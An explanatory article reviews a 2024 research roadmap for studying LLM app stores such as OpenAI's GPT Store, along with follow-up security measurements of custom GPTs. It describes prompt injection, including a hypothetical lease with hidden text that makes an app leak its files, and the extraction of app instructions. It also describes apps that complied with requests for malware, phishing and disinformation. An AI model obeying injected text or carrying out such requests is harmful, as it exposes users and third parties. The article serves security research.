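# The 2024 research roadmap for LLM app stores by Yanjie Zhao, Xinyi Hou and colleagues

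## LLM app stores in early 2024 and the origin of the paper

An LLM app store is an online platform where people publish, find and use small applications that run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI opened the best-known of these stores, the GPT Store, on 10 January 2024 (Axios, *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots*, 2024). Less than three months later, four researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China, submitted a paper on how to study it and its rivals. The published version, *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), sets out a three-stage research roadmap of data collection, security and privacy analysis, and ecosystem and market analysis. The researchers call the paper "a visionary document" and offer no specific framework or solution, so it consists mostly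 of proposals, with few findings.

The roadmap covers LLM app stores in general, but most of the early studies looked at custom GPTs, the apps in OpenAI's store. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs starting in December 2026.

### The parts of an LLM app

*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) defines an LLM app as an application built on a general-purpose model to do a particular job, using custom instructions, knowledge files and connections to outside services. A developer can usually make one without writing any code.

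The instructions are the developer's text telling the model how to behave, such as what its job is, what tone to take and what to refuse. Hou and colleagues call them the app's "source code". The comparison works well for copying, since anyone who has the instructions has most of the app, but less well for behaviour, because a model interprets its instructions and may answer the same question in different ways. The platform can also change the underlying model. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, custom GPTs switch automatically to a similar model when their old one is no longer available. An app's behaviour can therefore change even when its developer has not edited the instructions.

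Knowledge files are documents that the developer uploads, and the app retrieves relevant passages from them when a user asks something. Other users may see parts of these files in the app's answers or citations. Zhao and colleagues count this as a gain in transparency, but they also tell developers to filter private data out of the files. A company that had uploaded an internal document would probably care more about privacy than transparency. Developers can also switch on capabilities such as web browsing, image generation or running code.

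An action connects a custom GPT to an outside service. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* lists two things that the developer has to settle:

- how the GPT authenticates itself to the service (not at all, with a secret key, or through the user's own sign-in);
- a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the server to call, the requests it accepts and the data each request carries.

When a user asks for something the service can provide, the model fills in a request that fits the schema, ChatGPT sends it (sometimes after asking the user's permission), and the model works the result into its reply. The request may include relevant parts of what the user typed. OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with them, but it requires a public GPT with actions to link to a privacy policy. The help pages describing this date from the product's last months, but Hou and colleagues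 described the same schema and privacy policy requirements in July 2024.

Metadata is the information a store provides about an app: its name, creator, description, category, tags and date of last update. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noted in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* that OpenAI's interface returns fields that the web page does not display.

Hou and colleagues put all this into a formula,

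$$A = (M, K, [S]), \qquad S = (sc, pp),$$

where $M$ is the metadata, $K$ the set of knowledge files and $S$ an outside service, in square brackets because it is optional. The service in turn consists of a schema $sc$ and a privacy policy $pp$. Oddly, they put the instructions inside $M$. Zhao and colleagues put them with the knowledge files, under "raw data", and keep "metadata" for the information that helps a user choose an app. That seems the better division for anyone planning a study, since stores show descriptions to everybody while many developers keep their instructions to themselves.

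The example in the roadmap is an assistant from IKEA, the furniture retailer. Its launch notice, Ingka Group's *IKEA launches new AI-powered assistant in OpenAI GPT Store* (2024), dates from 5 February 2024. A user could describe a small apartment and a taste for sustainable materials and get suggestions to suit the room's dimensions and the budget. The user could also search a catalogue of thousands of products and check whether an item was available at a given location. In terms of the parts above, the instructions would make the model a furnishing adviser and the knowledge files would hold guides and product information. Checking availability would presumably take an action, because stock changes too often for an uploaded file to keep up. (This is a reconstruction from the features, as Ingka Group did not describe the configuration.)

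Zhao and colleagues use the case to argue that a business can avoid running its own LLM infrastructure, need fewer customer service staff and spend less on advertising. The first benefit follows from how the store works. They give no figures for the other two, and the assistant was then open only to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States. Ingka's data chief spoke of "several experiments".

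### Where the paper draws the line with mobile apps

Many phone apps now include a language model, but Zhao and colleagues don't count these as LLM apps. They distinguish the two by purpose and by where the app runs. A conventional mobile app may add an LLM as an extra feature, whereas an LLM app exists to use the model and could not work without it. A mobile app generally runs on the user's device and calls on outside computers when it needs them, while an LLM app depends on its host platform for computing power.

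Where the app runs is the most useful test for telling LLM apps from ordinary phone apps. A chatbot's own phone app would easily pass the test of purpose, and many ordinary phone apps do very little without a server. Hosting also matters more to researchers. They can download an Android app's package and take it apart, but a custom GPT has no package, so they can only read its store page and talk to it.

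The group did not apply this distinction very strictly. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines LLM apps simply as software powered by LLMs for specific tasks, which would again include many phone apps, although all six stores in the study were of the hosted kind.

### Managers, developers, users and outside services

Store managers are the companies that run the platforms. OpenAI runs the GPT Store, the question-and-answer company Quora runs Poe, and the Chinese technology company ByteDance runs Coze. They provide search, documentation and a way to get paid, and they set the rules. OpenAI announced in its launch post, *Introducing the GPT Store*, a review process with human and automated checks, a way for users to report a GPT, and a plan to pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their GPTs.

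Developers range from individual hobbyists to retailers as large as IKEA. They write their apps' instructions, choose the capabilities and decide where to publish. They can distribute their apps through official stores, social media, search engines and independent catalogues. These catalogues collect custom GPTs from OpenAI's store and from user submissions, and typically link back to ChatGPT, where visitors can use them.

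Users are individuals, businesses and other organisations. They browse, hold conversations and leave feedback, which Zhao and colleagues expect developers to use in the next version of an app.

The paper's definitions include providers of outside services only as something a developer connects to, not as a separate party. They are discussed later as a risk, since a breach at a provider exposes the app's users, and as candidates for certification by the store. They should count as a fourth party because they receive users' data. OpenAI does not let builders read the conversations people have with their GPTs, but a service connected through an action does receive parts of them. The developer chooses that service, so it could be the developer's own server.

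### Authors, dates and a companion agenda

Yanjie Zhao is the paper's first author, followed by Xinyi Hou, Shenao Wang and Haoyu Wang. Haoyu Wang is the corresponding author and was Hou's doctoral supervisor.

*ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* received the manuscript on 6 April 2024. According to Hou, it became available on 19 April on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review. The authors revised it on 26 September, the journal accepted it on 13 November, and the accepted text went online on 14 December. The journal formally published it on 24 May 2025, in its June issue.

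The published text of *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) combines material from April and September. In the April version, Zhao, Hou and colleagues mostly pair each risk with its precedent in mobile app stores and call for an adapted remedy. In the September revision, they explain why many of these risks are different for apps that generate text. They also add newer traffic figures and a much longer list of recommendations for store managers.

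The same four people posted a second agenda on the same day in April, this time with Shenao Wang as first author. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang and Hou, 2024) divides the supply chain into infrastructure (training data and software tools), the model lifecycle (from training through release to maintenance), and the downstream application ecosystem, where models reach the public. Custom GPTs are one of its examples of a downstream application. The app store roadmap therefore covers one part of this chain, and some of an app's problems start much earlier in it. If an attacker poisons a model's training data, for example, no store manager will find the fault by reading an app's description. Both agendas appeared in the same issue of the journal, according to *Xinyi Hou*, an author page in the computer science bibliography dblp.

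### The market in 2024 figures

Zhao and colleagues listed fifteen LLM app stores in a table to show that the stores had grown large enough to need study. Seven of the table's rows follow. All the numbers are lower bounds from 2024.

| Store | Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | OpenAI | 3 million | custom GPTs |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies | 200 million | visits a month |
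| JanitorAI | JanitorAI | 45.8 million | visits a month |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 27.45 million | downloads a month |
| Poe | Quora | 27 million | visits a month |
| FlowGPT | FlowGPT | 4 million | active users a month |
| Coze | ByteDance | 3 million | visits a month |

The original table puts all of these figures in a single column headed "Popularity", which is a mistake, or at least likely to cause one, because they measure different things and can't be ranked against each other. The GPT Store and Coze are both listed at 3 million, but the first figure counts apps and the second counts visits. Doubao's figure of around 27 million counts downloads, which happen roughly once per device, while Poe's similar figure counts website visits, which one person may make every day. The 200 million monthly visits to Character.AI, a site for talking with invented characters, could come from far fewer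 people. The paper is also inconsistent about Coze's 3 million, which are visits in the table and "monthly active users" in the text, with the same traffic analysis as the source for both.

Two of the figures cover more than the app stores themselves. The figure of 3 million custom GPTs comes from OpenAI's launch post of January 2024 and includes every version of ChatGPT that users had created in the two months since OpenAI announced the feature. The store lists only GPTs that their makers have opened to everyone, not those shared by link. Su and colleagues found fewer than 800,000 in the largest independent catalogue in March 2024 and suggested that private GPTs might explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues give 18 million monthly visits for HuggingChat, a chatbot service from the AI company Hugging Face, but they cite an analysis of huggingface.co, the company's whole site, where people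 also download models and datasets.

The counts from independent catalogues are no more reliable. Su and colleagues recorded 97,000 GPTs on GPTStore.AI on 28 March 2024, while the roadmap lists 179,895 there on 1 April. Another catalogue, GPTs Hunter, advertised 507,000 GPTs on its homepage, but its categories added up to 323,000.

These figures support only fairly modest conclusions. Millions of people were using these platforms in 2024, and users had made millions of LLM apps. A rough comparison of the sites measured by visits puts Character.AI and JanitorAI as the two busiest. Both are for conversation with characters, and Zhao, Hou and colleagues describe JanitorAI as a site for emotional companionship aimed at adults. The examples in the paper's introduction, which include a furniture assistant and learning aids, do not suggest this kind of use.

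### Mobile app stores as the precedent

Zhao, Hou and colleagues base their argument for a new field on an older one, the study of mobile app stores. Researchers had been mining these stores for over a decade. The roadmap cites a 2012 paper by Mark Harman, Yue Jia and Yuanyuan Zhang that treated a store as a body of data combining technical facts, user opinions and business facts. By 2024 researchers had methods for dealing with most of the problems that arise in a store. They could detect cloned apps by comparing their code, and malware by analysing an app's code or watching it run. They looked for ranking fraud in suspicious patterns of chart positions, ratings and reviews. Others mined user reviews for complaints, or compared privacy policies with the law.

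One of these studies, which Xie and colleagues take as their starting point, found more than 10,000 apps with names imitating those of the top 500 on Google Play and classed over half of them as malicious.

Zhao and colleagues saw almost no comparable research on LLM app stores. They write that research on LLMs concentrates on the models and leaves out the ecosystem around them, and they note an "absence of in-depth studies" of the stores. That was a fair description in April 2024, when the GPT Store was three months old. It was less fair by the time the journal published the paper, which cites eight early studies of LLM apps and their misuse. The group wrote three of these itself and posted them after the first version of the roadmap.

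They had better grounds for doubting that the mobile methods would work unchanged on LLM apps. Clone detectors for phone apps compare code, but LLM apps have instructions instead, and these are often hidden. Malware scanners examine a fixed program, while an LLM app generates new output in each conversation and may produce something harmful only when a user asks in a certain way.

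## The research agenda the paper set out in 2024

Zhao and colleagues arranged the three stages so that the data collected in the first supports the other two.

### Data collection

Raw data includes the instructions, knowledge files, sign-in method for outside services, those services' privacy policies, conversation starters (suggested opening questions) and the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its answers. Metadata covers the name, creator, description, sample chats and frequently asked questions. User feedback consists of ratings, rankings, reviews, social media mentions and usage figures such as the number of conversations, daily active users and the retention rate (the share of users who keep using the app over a given period).

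Outsiders can read most metadata on a store's public pages, but probably only the store has an app's retention rate. Instructions were easier to get than one might expect. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month study of the top 10,000 GPTs, which found nearly 90% of their instructions exposed. A method for extracting instructions would be as useful to someone who wants to clone an app as to a researcher.

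Zhao and colleagues proposed cleaning the data by removing duplicates, dealing with missing values and standardising the text by splitting it into words, lowercasing it and dropping punctuation and very common words. They would also remove spam reviews, apps with too little information or too few users, personal information and malicious content.

This is reasonable preparation for a market study, but it would destroy much of the evidence for a security study. Removing duplicates deletes clones, and removing spam reviews deletes traces of ranking fraud. Requiring a minimum number of users would exclude a fake app in its first week. Even removing common words can reverse a sentence's meaning, since a typical word list would turn "Do not reveal these instructions" into "reveal instructions". Researchers would need to keep the original data untouched and clean a copy differently for each question,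 which the paper does not mention.

### Twelve security risks

Zhao and colleagues attach eight of their twelve risks to raw data.

- **Cloning** is copying someone's app without permission. The suggested way to detect it is to look for duplicated patterns in instructions.
- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Some are familiar, such as weak encryption and predictable passwords. Others are particular to language models, such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that the model takes for an order, and jailbreaking, where a user talks the model out of its restrictions.
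- **Malicious apps** contain harmful material, produce harmful output, link to dangerous websites or behave very differently from their descriptions.
- **Outside services** can expose an app's users if they have poor security. The suggested remedy is to give each service only the data and access it needs.
- **Tracking and profiling** without consent is worse with a language model because it can infer personal facts from messages that seem harmless.
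- **App protection** is a risk that comes from a defence. Developers may scramble an app to stop others copying it, which also makes real threats harder to spot.
- **Advertising fraud** includes hidden payments and misleading advertisements, which an LLM app could write into its answers.
- **Policy violations** are breaches of the store's rules, and may occur only in some conversations.

Fake apps are the one risk attached to metadata. They impersonate a legitimate app to deceive users or steal information. A cloner copies what an app does, while the maker of a fake app copies its identity, and the same person may well do both. (The group measured these two kinds of imitation in a separate study later in 2024.)

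The remaining three risks concern user feedback. Ranking fraud means using bots to create false ratings, downloads or reviews, or stuffing a listing with keywords. Malicious store optimisation means faking engagement or ratings to climb in search results. Spam reviews are fake or harmful reviews, often posted in bulk. One batch of fake five-star reviews would count as all three, so anyone measuring these risks would have to redefine them. Keyword stuffing would also fit better under metadata, because the developer puts the keywords in the name or description.

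### One app worked through the scheme

Suppose a store lists an app called Lease Reader, which explains tenancy agreements and drafts letters to landlords. Its developer has written instructions, uploaded a handbook of tenancy law and added an action that connects to a service that prints and posts letters. For each risk, the table gives an invented problem that either harms Lease Reader or is caused by it.

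| Risk | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Another developer republishes its instructions under a new name | Both apps' instructions, or their descriptions if the instructions are hidden |
| Vulnerabilities | Hidden text in a lease makes the model disclose its knowledge files | Test conversations with a doctored lease |
| Malicious apps | The description promises neutral advice, but the app steers renters to one paid website | The description, the instructions and test conversations |
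| Outside services | The posting service receives the whole lease when it needs only the letter and address | The action's schema |
| Tracking and profiling | The action also sends the renter's income to the developer's server | The schema and privacy policy |
| App protection | The model refuses to disclose its instructions, so nobody can confirm the steering | Refusals in test conversations |
| Advertising fraud | Answers present paid offers of deposit insurance as advice | Test conversations |
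| Policy violations | The app will draft a threatening letter if a user asks in a certain way | The store's rules and test conversations |
| Fake apps | A stranger publishes "Lease Reader Official" | Names, creators and descriptions |
| Ranking fraud | Hundreds of top ratings arrive overnight | Ratings with dates |
| Malicious store optimisation | Bots open thousands of short conversations to lift it in searches for "lease" | Conversation counts compared with retention |
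| Spam reviews | Forty reviews praise it in nearly the same words | Review texts and reviewers' histories |

Five of the rows depend on test conversations, which are missing from the data collection stage. The only conversation data Zhao and colleagues list there are the number of user conversations and the sample chats on an app's page, and a dishonest developer is unlikely to choose a sample chat that exposes the app's problems. This is probably the most serious gap in the scheme, since what the model writes in conversation is their main reason for treating LLM apps differently from mobile apps.

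### Privacy duties

Under the roadmap, developers should keep private data and confidential information about businesses and public bodies out of an app's instructions as well as its knowledge files. Before collecting users' information to improve an app, developers should explain what they collect, why and how, and get consent. The app should also remove private details from what users type before the developer receives it. Stores should check that apps comply and tell users about each app's privacy practices, much as mobile app stores do with privacy labels.

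The filtering duty seems to fall on the wrong party. The developer of a custom GPT has no code running between the user and the model, so only the platform could filter a message before the model reads it. (The developer could instruct the model to leave private details out of requests to outside services, which would help a little.)

OpenAI did little of the checking that the paper asks of stores. According to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025), it did not review the content of the privacy policies it required. The researchers followed the policy links for 109 outside domains and could open 92. Nine of the others were invalid, including one that was still a placeholder, and five led only to the service's homepage. *Do No Harm?* (2026) found accessible policies for only 73 (43%) of 170 medical GPTs with actions. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one counts domains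 and the other counts apps. Software can find a dead link in seconds, and Google already offers Android developers pre-review checks that catch broken privacy policy links.

### Developers, rankings and trends

For the market stage, Zhao and colleagues offer more advice to stores than research questions. They want stores to give developers better documentation, testing tools that simulate users, lists of certified outside services, help moving apps between platforms, and bonuses for quality. They also recommend dialogue flow designers, intent mappers and entity recognisers. These tools are mostly for older chatbots, whose developers had to script conversations and list the phrases users might type. A language model can do most of that from plain instructions.

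For users, Zhao, Hou and colleagues propose recommendations based on preferences, history and ratings, and consistent classification of apps by function, industry or audience. Stores would also analyse users' behaviour and reviews to spot trends, find common complaints and compare tastes across regions and cultures. They would exclude apps that violate "social morality", which the paper does not define.

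Zhao and colleagues wrote that research on recommending LLM apps was largely unexplored. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), a team that included three of the roadmap's four authors, took up the problem in *LaQual*. They found that stores still ranked apps mainly by metrics such as usage, favourites and release date. Their system uses a language model to label each app from its description, then matches the label to a category. Next, it discards weak apps based on engagement and feature counts, adjusted so that older apps don't gain an advantage from accumulated totals. Finally, a model writes tasks and scoring criteria suited to the category and tests the remaining apps on them.

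The scores' rank correlation with human judgements was 0.62 for legal consulting and 0.60 for travel planning, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is good enough to draw up a shortlist, but probably not to choose between two similar apps.

### Advice to store managers and policymakers

Most of the recommendations are for store managers. Developers would fill in a submission checklist covering encryption, the security certificates of outside services, steps against bias and the handling of user data. Automated tools would let them find common faults before submitting. Riskier apps would get a stricter review, possibly including a discussion with the developer. A public dashboard would show review times, common reasons for rejection and trends in security problems. A bug bounty would pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

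Reviewing apps by risk is only partly practical. A store could automatically send every app with an action for stricter review. But Zhao and colleagues also want closer scrutiny of apps that handle sensitive data, which are hard to identify because someone may type their medical history into any app with a text box. The dashboard would have taken little effort by comparison and given researchers figures they cannot collect from outside.

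Zhao, Hou and colleagues ask policymakers for adaptable rules on privacy, consent and content moderation, and for standards for disclosing AI-generated content and assigning accountability for it. Assigning accountability is the hard part, because a developer, a platform and an outside service may all have contributed to one harmful answer. They raise the question of liability but don't propose how to divide it.

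### The argument from mobile app stores

The case for the whole agenda is an argument by analogy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Mobile app stores grew so large that they needed systematic analysis.
2. LLM app stores resemble mobile app stores.
3. LLM apps generate new output in every conversation, which conventional mobile apps generally do not.
4. Researchers should therefore adapt the methods they developed for mobile stores, with changes to deal with generated output.

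Mobile stores did need analysis. There was enough research for *Overcoming Language Dichotomies* (2018) to divide it into branches, including app features, releases, user reviews, security and comparisons between stores. The problems remain large. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company rejected over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions in 2025, including more than 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or misleading users. It blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, and Google blocked 160 million. Both companies count only what they caught, and they have an interest in looking vigilant. The figures show that stores need policing, but they reveal little about how much outside research helped, because neither company credits academic methods for the results.

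LLM app stores most resemble mobile app stores at the storefront, where both have search, rankings, reviews and many unknown developers. Wang and colleagues cite users' complaints about keyword stuffing, fake reviews and misleading updates in LLM app stores, though complaints are weaker evidence than a measurement. Both kinds of store can also leave researchers unable to see how an app is built, which makes them more alike than Zhao and colleagues suggest. Harman and colleagues had already noted that mobile stores don't provide source code, according to *GitHub Marketplace for Practitioners and Researchers to Date* (2022). They extracted features from written descriptions and looked for correlations with other data. Researchers who could see only a custom GPT's store page were in a similar position.

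LLM apps resemble mobile apps less than their stores do, and parts of the agenda seem to be carried over from mobile research. The paper mentions fake downloads and download volumes, but nobody downloads a hosted app. It also warns that developers may obfuscate an app to protect its model, but OpenAI keeps the model behind a custom GPT, so the developer has none to protect.

Because an LLM app generates its output, it may behave well in one conversation and badly in the next even if nobody has changed it. Mobile apps can also change after approval. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had passed review with something harmless, such as a puzzle or calculator, and then altered the software to commit fraud. In those cases, though, a reviewer can at least inspect the altered version.

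A small calculation shows what this means for reviewers. Suppose an app gives a harmful answer in a fraction $p$ of conversations, independently each time. The chance that $n$ test conversations reveal the problem is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 200, twenty conversations have only about a 10% chance of catching it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 600. Reviewers can do better by asking the questions most likely to cause trouble, but checking millions of apps is still a lot of work. Researchers were slow to take up this part of the agenda. As late as December 2025, *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* described earlier work as mostly measuring stores and auditing apps in batches, and complemented it with a study of attacks during live conversations.

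### The lack of priorities

The agenda is broad, and Zhao and colleagues do not rank the twelve risks by likelihood or harm, so researchers have to guess where to begin. They also give no measures for the risks and no hypotheses that a study could test. They offered the paper as a "visionary document", which is in effect their answer to these criticisms.

The paper's origins support that answer. It appeared in a special issue that grew out of a workshop. On the page *2030 Software Engineering* (2024), the workshop's organisers invited researchers to share their vision for the next decade. They had extended the deadline to 5 April 2024, and the journal recorded receiving the manuscript the next day. Pezzè, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *A 2030 Roadmap for Software Engineering*, report that the workshop drew 76 submissions and that the journal selected 33 papers and added four by its editors.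 They summarise the paper on LLM app stores as a call for governance frameworks.

A vision paper can reasonably leave out detailed methods, but leaving out priorities is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues could have argued, for example, that leaks through outside services deserve attention before advertising fraud. They could also have proposed a hypothesis, such as that most apps with actions collect data their descriptions do not mention, and a way to test it. Because they did neither, later studies can show that a listed risk exists and how common it is, but hardly any result could show that the agenda was wrong.

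### What changed between April and September

All twelve risks were already in the April version. In September, Zhao and colleagues added explanations of how language models change the problem for all but two of them, app protection and malicious store optimisation. Their most useful change was to the entry on cloning, where they replaced their April suggestion of adapting "code fingerprinting" from mobile research with looking for duplicated prompts. They also removed the example tag "works offline", which made little sense for apps that run on a platform's computers.

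The April version had a few sentences of recommendations for each group, with researchers and policymakers sharing a paragraph. The revision added the checklist, risk-based review, dashboard and bug bounty, and introduced them with a remark about "the need for more concrete and actionable recommendations". That remark sounds like a reply to reviewers, and Pezzè and colleagues say that authors revised their papers in response to reviewers' comments and the workshop discussions.

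In July, the group posted its own security study of LLM app stores. The revised roadmap cites it for a framework that identifies misleading descriptions, the collection of sensitive information and harmful output. The September explanations came after the study and may already reflect its findings, so the April list, which came before it, is fairer to compare with the group's security measurements.

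## Security measurements of six app stores, 2024

Between May and November 2024, Zhao, Hou and colleagues built a large dataset of custom GPTs and used it in two security studies. The studies cover malicious apps, data collection by outside services, fake apps and cloning. They do not cover ranking fraud or spam reviews, although the dataset includes ratings and reviews.

### GPTZoo

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) carried out the data collection stage for one store in *GPTZoo*. Their dataset describes 730,420 custom GPTs with 21 attributes each, such as description, category, number of conversations and average rating. OpenAI's store lets visitors search by keyword but does not list every GPT, so the researchers took most of their data from GPTs App, an independent catalogue. They checked it against OpenAI's pages, using the unique ID in each GPT's link.

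They began with 810,344 links. Dropping records with missing or anomalous values left 763,472, and removing repeated IDs left 730,420. They matched duplicates by ID, not by text, so clones stayed in the dataset. Dropping records with anomalous values may have removed some evidence of ranking fraud.

The instructions, knowledge files and outside services were much harder to collect. By 24 May 2024, the researchers had collected them for just over 16,000 GPTs, about 2% of the total. They kept this material out of the public dataset for ethical reasons.

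Most of these apps had little or no use. The dataset shows no conversations for 414,720 GPTs and only ten each for another 262,473, together 93% of the total. The number of harmful apps is therefore a poor measure of how many people they reach.

### Three layers of concern

For the first security study, Hou and colleagues spent five months collecting 786,036 apps from six stores: the GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Character.AI and Cici, a ByteDance platform mainly for virtual characters. They divided the problems into three layers, each with its own tests.

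- **Abusive potential** covers apps that may mislead users or mishandle their data. Llama3-8B, a small language model from Meta, scored from 0 to 1 how well each app's instructions matched its description, and the researchers counted anything below 0.6 as a mismatch. They also compared the data types named in each action's schema with those in a privacy policy.
- **Malicious intent** covers apps with harmful instructions. Llama3-8B scored the instructions for 14 kinds of harmful content. A second detector looked for words from ToxicDict, a dictionary of 31,783 terms in eight languages that the group compiled from store policies, public word lists, suggestions by OpenAI's GPT-4o and machine translation. An app had to fail both tests to count.
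- **Exploitable vulnerabilities** covers apps that would help an attacker. The researchers used keywords to pick out likely candidates and asked them for help with malware, phishing, data theft, attacks that overload a server, and disinformation. They tried five requests of each kind, up to three times each, and tested the results in a controlled environment.

| Finding | Count | Number checked | Share |
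|---|---|---|---|
| Description did not match instructions | 15,146 apps | 42,892 apps | 35.3% |
| Action collected undeclared sensitive data | 1,688 actions | 5,767 actions | 29.3% |
| Malicious intent | 15,996 apps | 57,317 apps | 27.9% |
| Harmful content in knowledge files | 198 files | 559 files | 35.4% |
| Carried out harmful requests | 616 apps | 31,494 apps | 2.0% |

The 31,494 apps in the last row are all those that failed at least one of the two tests for malicious intent. The researchers searched these for keywords before talking to any of them. They do not report how many apps they then talked to, so the share of those that complied is unknown.

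The group also published a few test apps with harmful content of its own, which passed store review, and then deleted them.

### Which apps the percentages describe

The 15,996 apps with malicious intent make up 27.9% of the apps whose instructions the researchers had, but only 2.0% of all the apps collected. Neither percentage is a good estimate for the stores as a whole, because the 2.0% is calculated as if every app with unknown instructions were harmless, and the 27.9% depends heavily on which stores made instructions easy to get.

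| Store | Apps collected | Instructions obtained | Malicious intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.2% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.3% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.3% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | 0% |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.8% |

FlowGPT accounts for 4% of the apps but 44% of the instructions and 13,562 of the 15,996 apps with malicious intent. Without FlowGPT, the overall rate of malicious intent falls from 27.9% to 7.5%.

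The zero for Cici is uninformative because the researchers had no instructions to test. The zero for Coze is based on 3% of its apps, all from developers who had made their instructions public. Character.AI's results show that such zeros can be misleading. Its rate for abusive potential was 0% in the July 2024 version of the study because the researchers had not compared any of its descriptions with instructions. In a revised version later submitted for publication, Hou and colleagues compared 1,657 of its apps, and the rate rose to 16.2%.

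The researchers acknowledge that the 25.8% rate for Character.AI is high partly because of how they found the apps. The site does not list all its apps, so they searched for 232 keywords drawn from the ToxicDict categories.

Missing instructions also weaken one of the study's negative results. Some developers use a web domain as their name, and VirusTotal, which combines many security scanners, marked 677 of these domains as malicious or suspicious. Only 106 of the 4,264 apps from those developers showed malicious intent, so Hou and colleagues concluded that a developer's domain is an unreliable warning sign. But they probably never tested most of the 4,264 apps, because nearly all were in the GPT Store, where they had instructions for only 3.5% of apps.

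The sample of knowledge files is even smaller. Hou and colleagues counted 192,714 files but could download only 559, all of them plain CSV tables. They warn that knowledge files could carry malware, but they do not separate the files VirusTotal flagged from those that only contained words in ToxicDict.

They acknowledge some of this, saying that the six stores may not represent all LLM apps, that uneven data may skew the results, and that they could not thoroughly assess stores that did not provide instructions. These warnings are fair, but the abstract gives the counts without the denominators.

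### What the labels mean

In most cases of "malicious intent", the detectors had found sexual content, violence or profanity, though the term suggests a developer who wants to hurt someone. The most common ToxicDict words in the flagged material were "violent", "intimate" and "violence", and the top fifteen also included "love", "fight" and "power". Two such words were enough to fail the dictionary test, so a romance character or a fantasy battle game could easily fail it. The other test was also easy to fail. It added up an app's scores for all 14 categories and flagged the app if the total reached 0.6, which could happen with a score of 0.1 in six of them.

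FlowGPT allows adult apps as long as developers mark them. Hou and colleagues had instructions for 11,462 marked apps and found "malicious intent" in 77.9% of them, or about 8,900. These adult apps made up more than half of all the apps found to have malicious intent. Some of the others were plainly dangerous. One FlowGPT app had a meaningless greeting as its description, but its instructions were to accept harmful requests, including requests for ransomware.

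The abstract also states that the 15,996 apps "generated harmful content". The detectors read only the developers' instructions, so the number doesn't measure the apps' output.

In the revised version, Hou and colleagues report that they checked a random sample of 374 results and found 92.5% accurate. They add that the language model can recognise that a phrase such as "Don't output violent content" is harmless. This is a good answer to the worry that the detectors misread the instructions. It does not justify the label "malicious", because a human checker who counts sexual content as malicious would agree with the detector.

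The total for "misleading descriptions" also includes apps that may not have been meant to mislead. Hou and colleagues count an app called Book Summary, whose instructions consisted of the word "hello", though they attribute cases like this to oversight, inexperience or experimentation. Missing information and mismatched details were frequent reasons for low scores.

The over-collection figure is probably the weakest. The method looked for data types in the schema and apparently did not separate what a service receives from what it returns. The ten actions with the most undeclared types of sensitive data include connections to the US National Park Service, the medical literature database PubMed and the Greek government's open data site. The park service was counted as over-collecting nine types, including passport, latitude, longitude and photo, but the schema is much more likely to describe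 what the service sends back, such as a park's location and pictures. "Passport" may refer to the souvenir booklets that visitors get stamped. Eight of the ten actions appeared in only one app each.

The privacy policies were better evidence of disorder. Actions titled "Get weather data" linked to 20 different policies, and some apps linked to a policy unrelated to the service they used.

"Exploitable vulnerability" means something different here than in the roadmap. Zhao and colleagues used "vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that let an attacker steal data from an app or make it misbehave. The 616 apps did roughly what their users asked, and the victims would be other people. In the revised version, Hou and colleagues call the same 616 "apps with backdoors", which they define as apps that someone deliberately designed with a weakness. But the apps were responding to ordinary requests, which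 don't use a hidden way in and can't show that a weakness was deliberate.

Hou and colleagues also do not report testing the same requests on the underlying models without app instructions, so it is unclear how much those instructions affected the results. They concede in the revised version that apps without malicious intent can also be misused, mainly because of weak safety training in the model, but they leave that question aside.

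The total of 616 may include some apps more than once. It is the sum of the counts for five kinds of harm (198 for malware, 28 for phishing, 47 for data theft, 172 for server attacks and 171 for disinformation), and in a random sample of ten of these apps, every one complied with some requests for at least two kinds of harm.

A separate study, *Beyond Jailbreak*, tested 199 apps chosen for their popularity on four platforms. Of these, 17 (8.5%) carried out malicious tasks when asked directly. The study also reports that well-designed instructions made apps harder to abuse, which suggests that developers can reduce abuse even though they do not control the model.

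Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to OpenAI, and 1,643 of them (64%) had disappeared from the GPT Store by the time the team submitted its revised paper. Some developers may have deleted their own apps, but only 5,462 apps in the whole collection (0.7%) disappeared during the five months of data gathering, so the reports very likely had an effect. This is probably the best evidence that many flagged apps broke a rule OpenAI was willing to enforce.

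### Copied names

Xie and colleagues used data from the same six stores to study squatting and cloning. They first tried AppCrazy, a tool that Hu, Wang and colleagues had built for *Mobile App Squatting* (2020). Haoyu Wang is also the roadmap's corresponding author. AppCrazy generates variations of an app's name, for example by doubling a letter or removing punctuation. It produced 625 variations of the names of ten popular custom GPTs, and the researchers found 28 squatting apps among the matches in GPTZoo.

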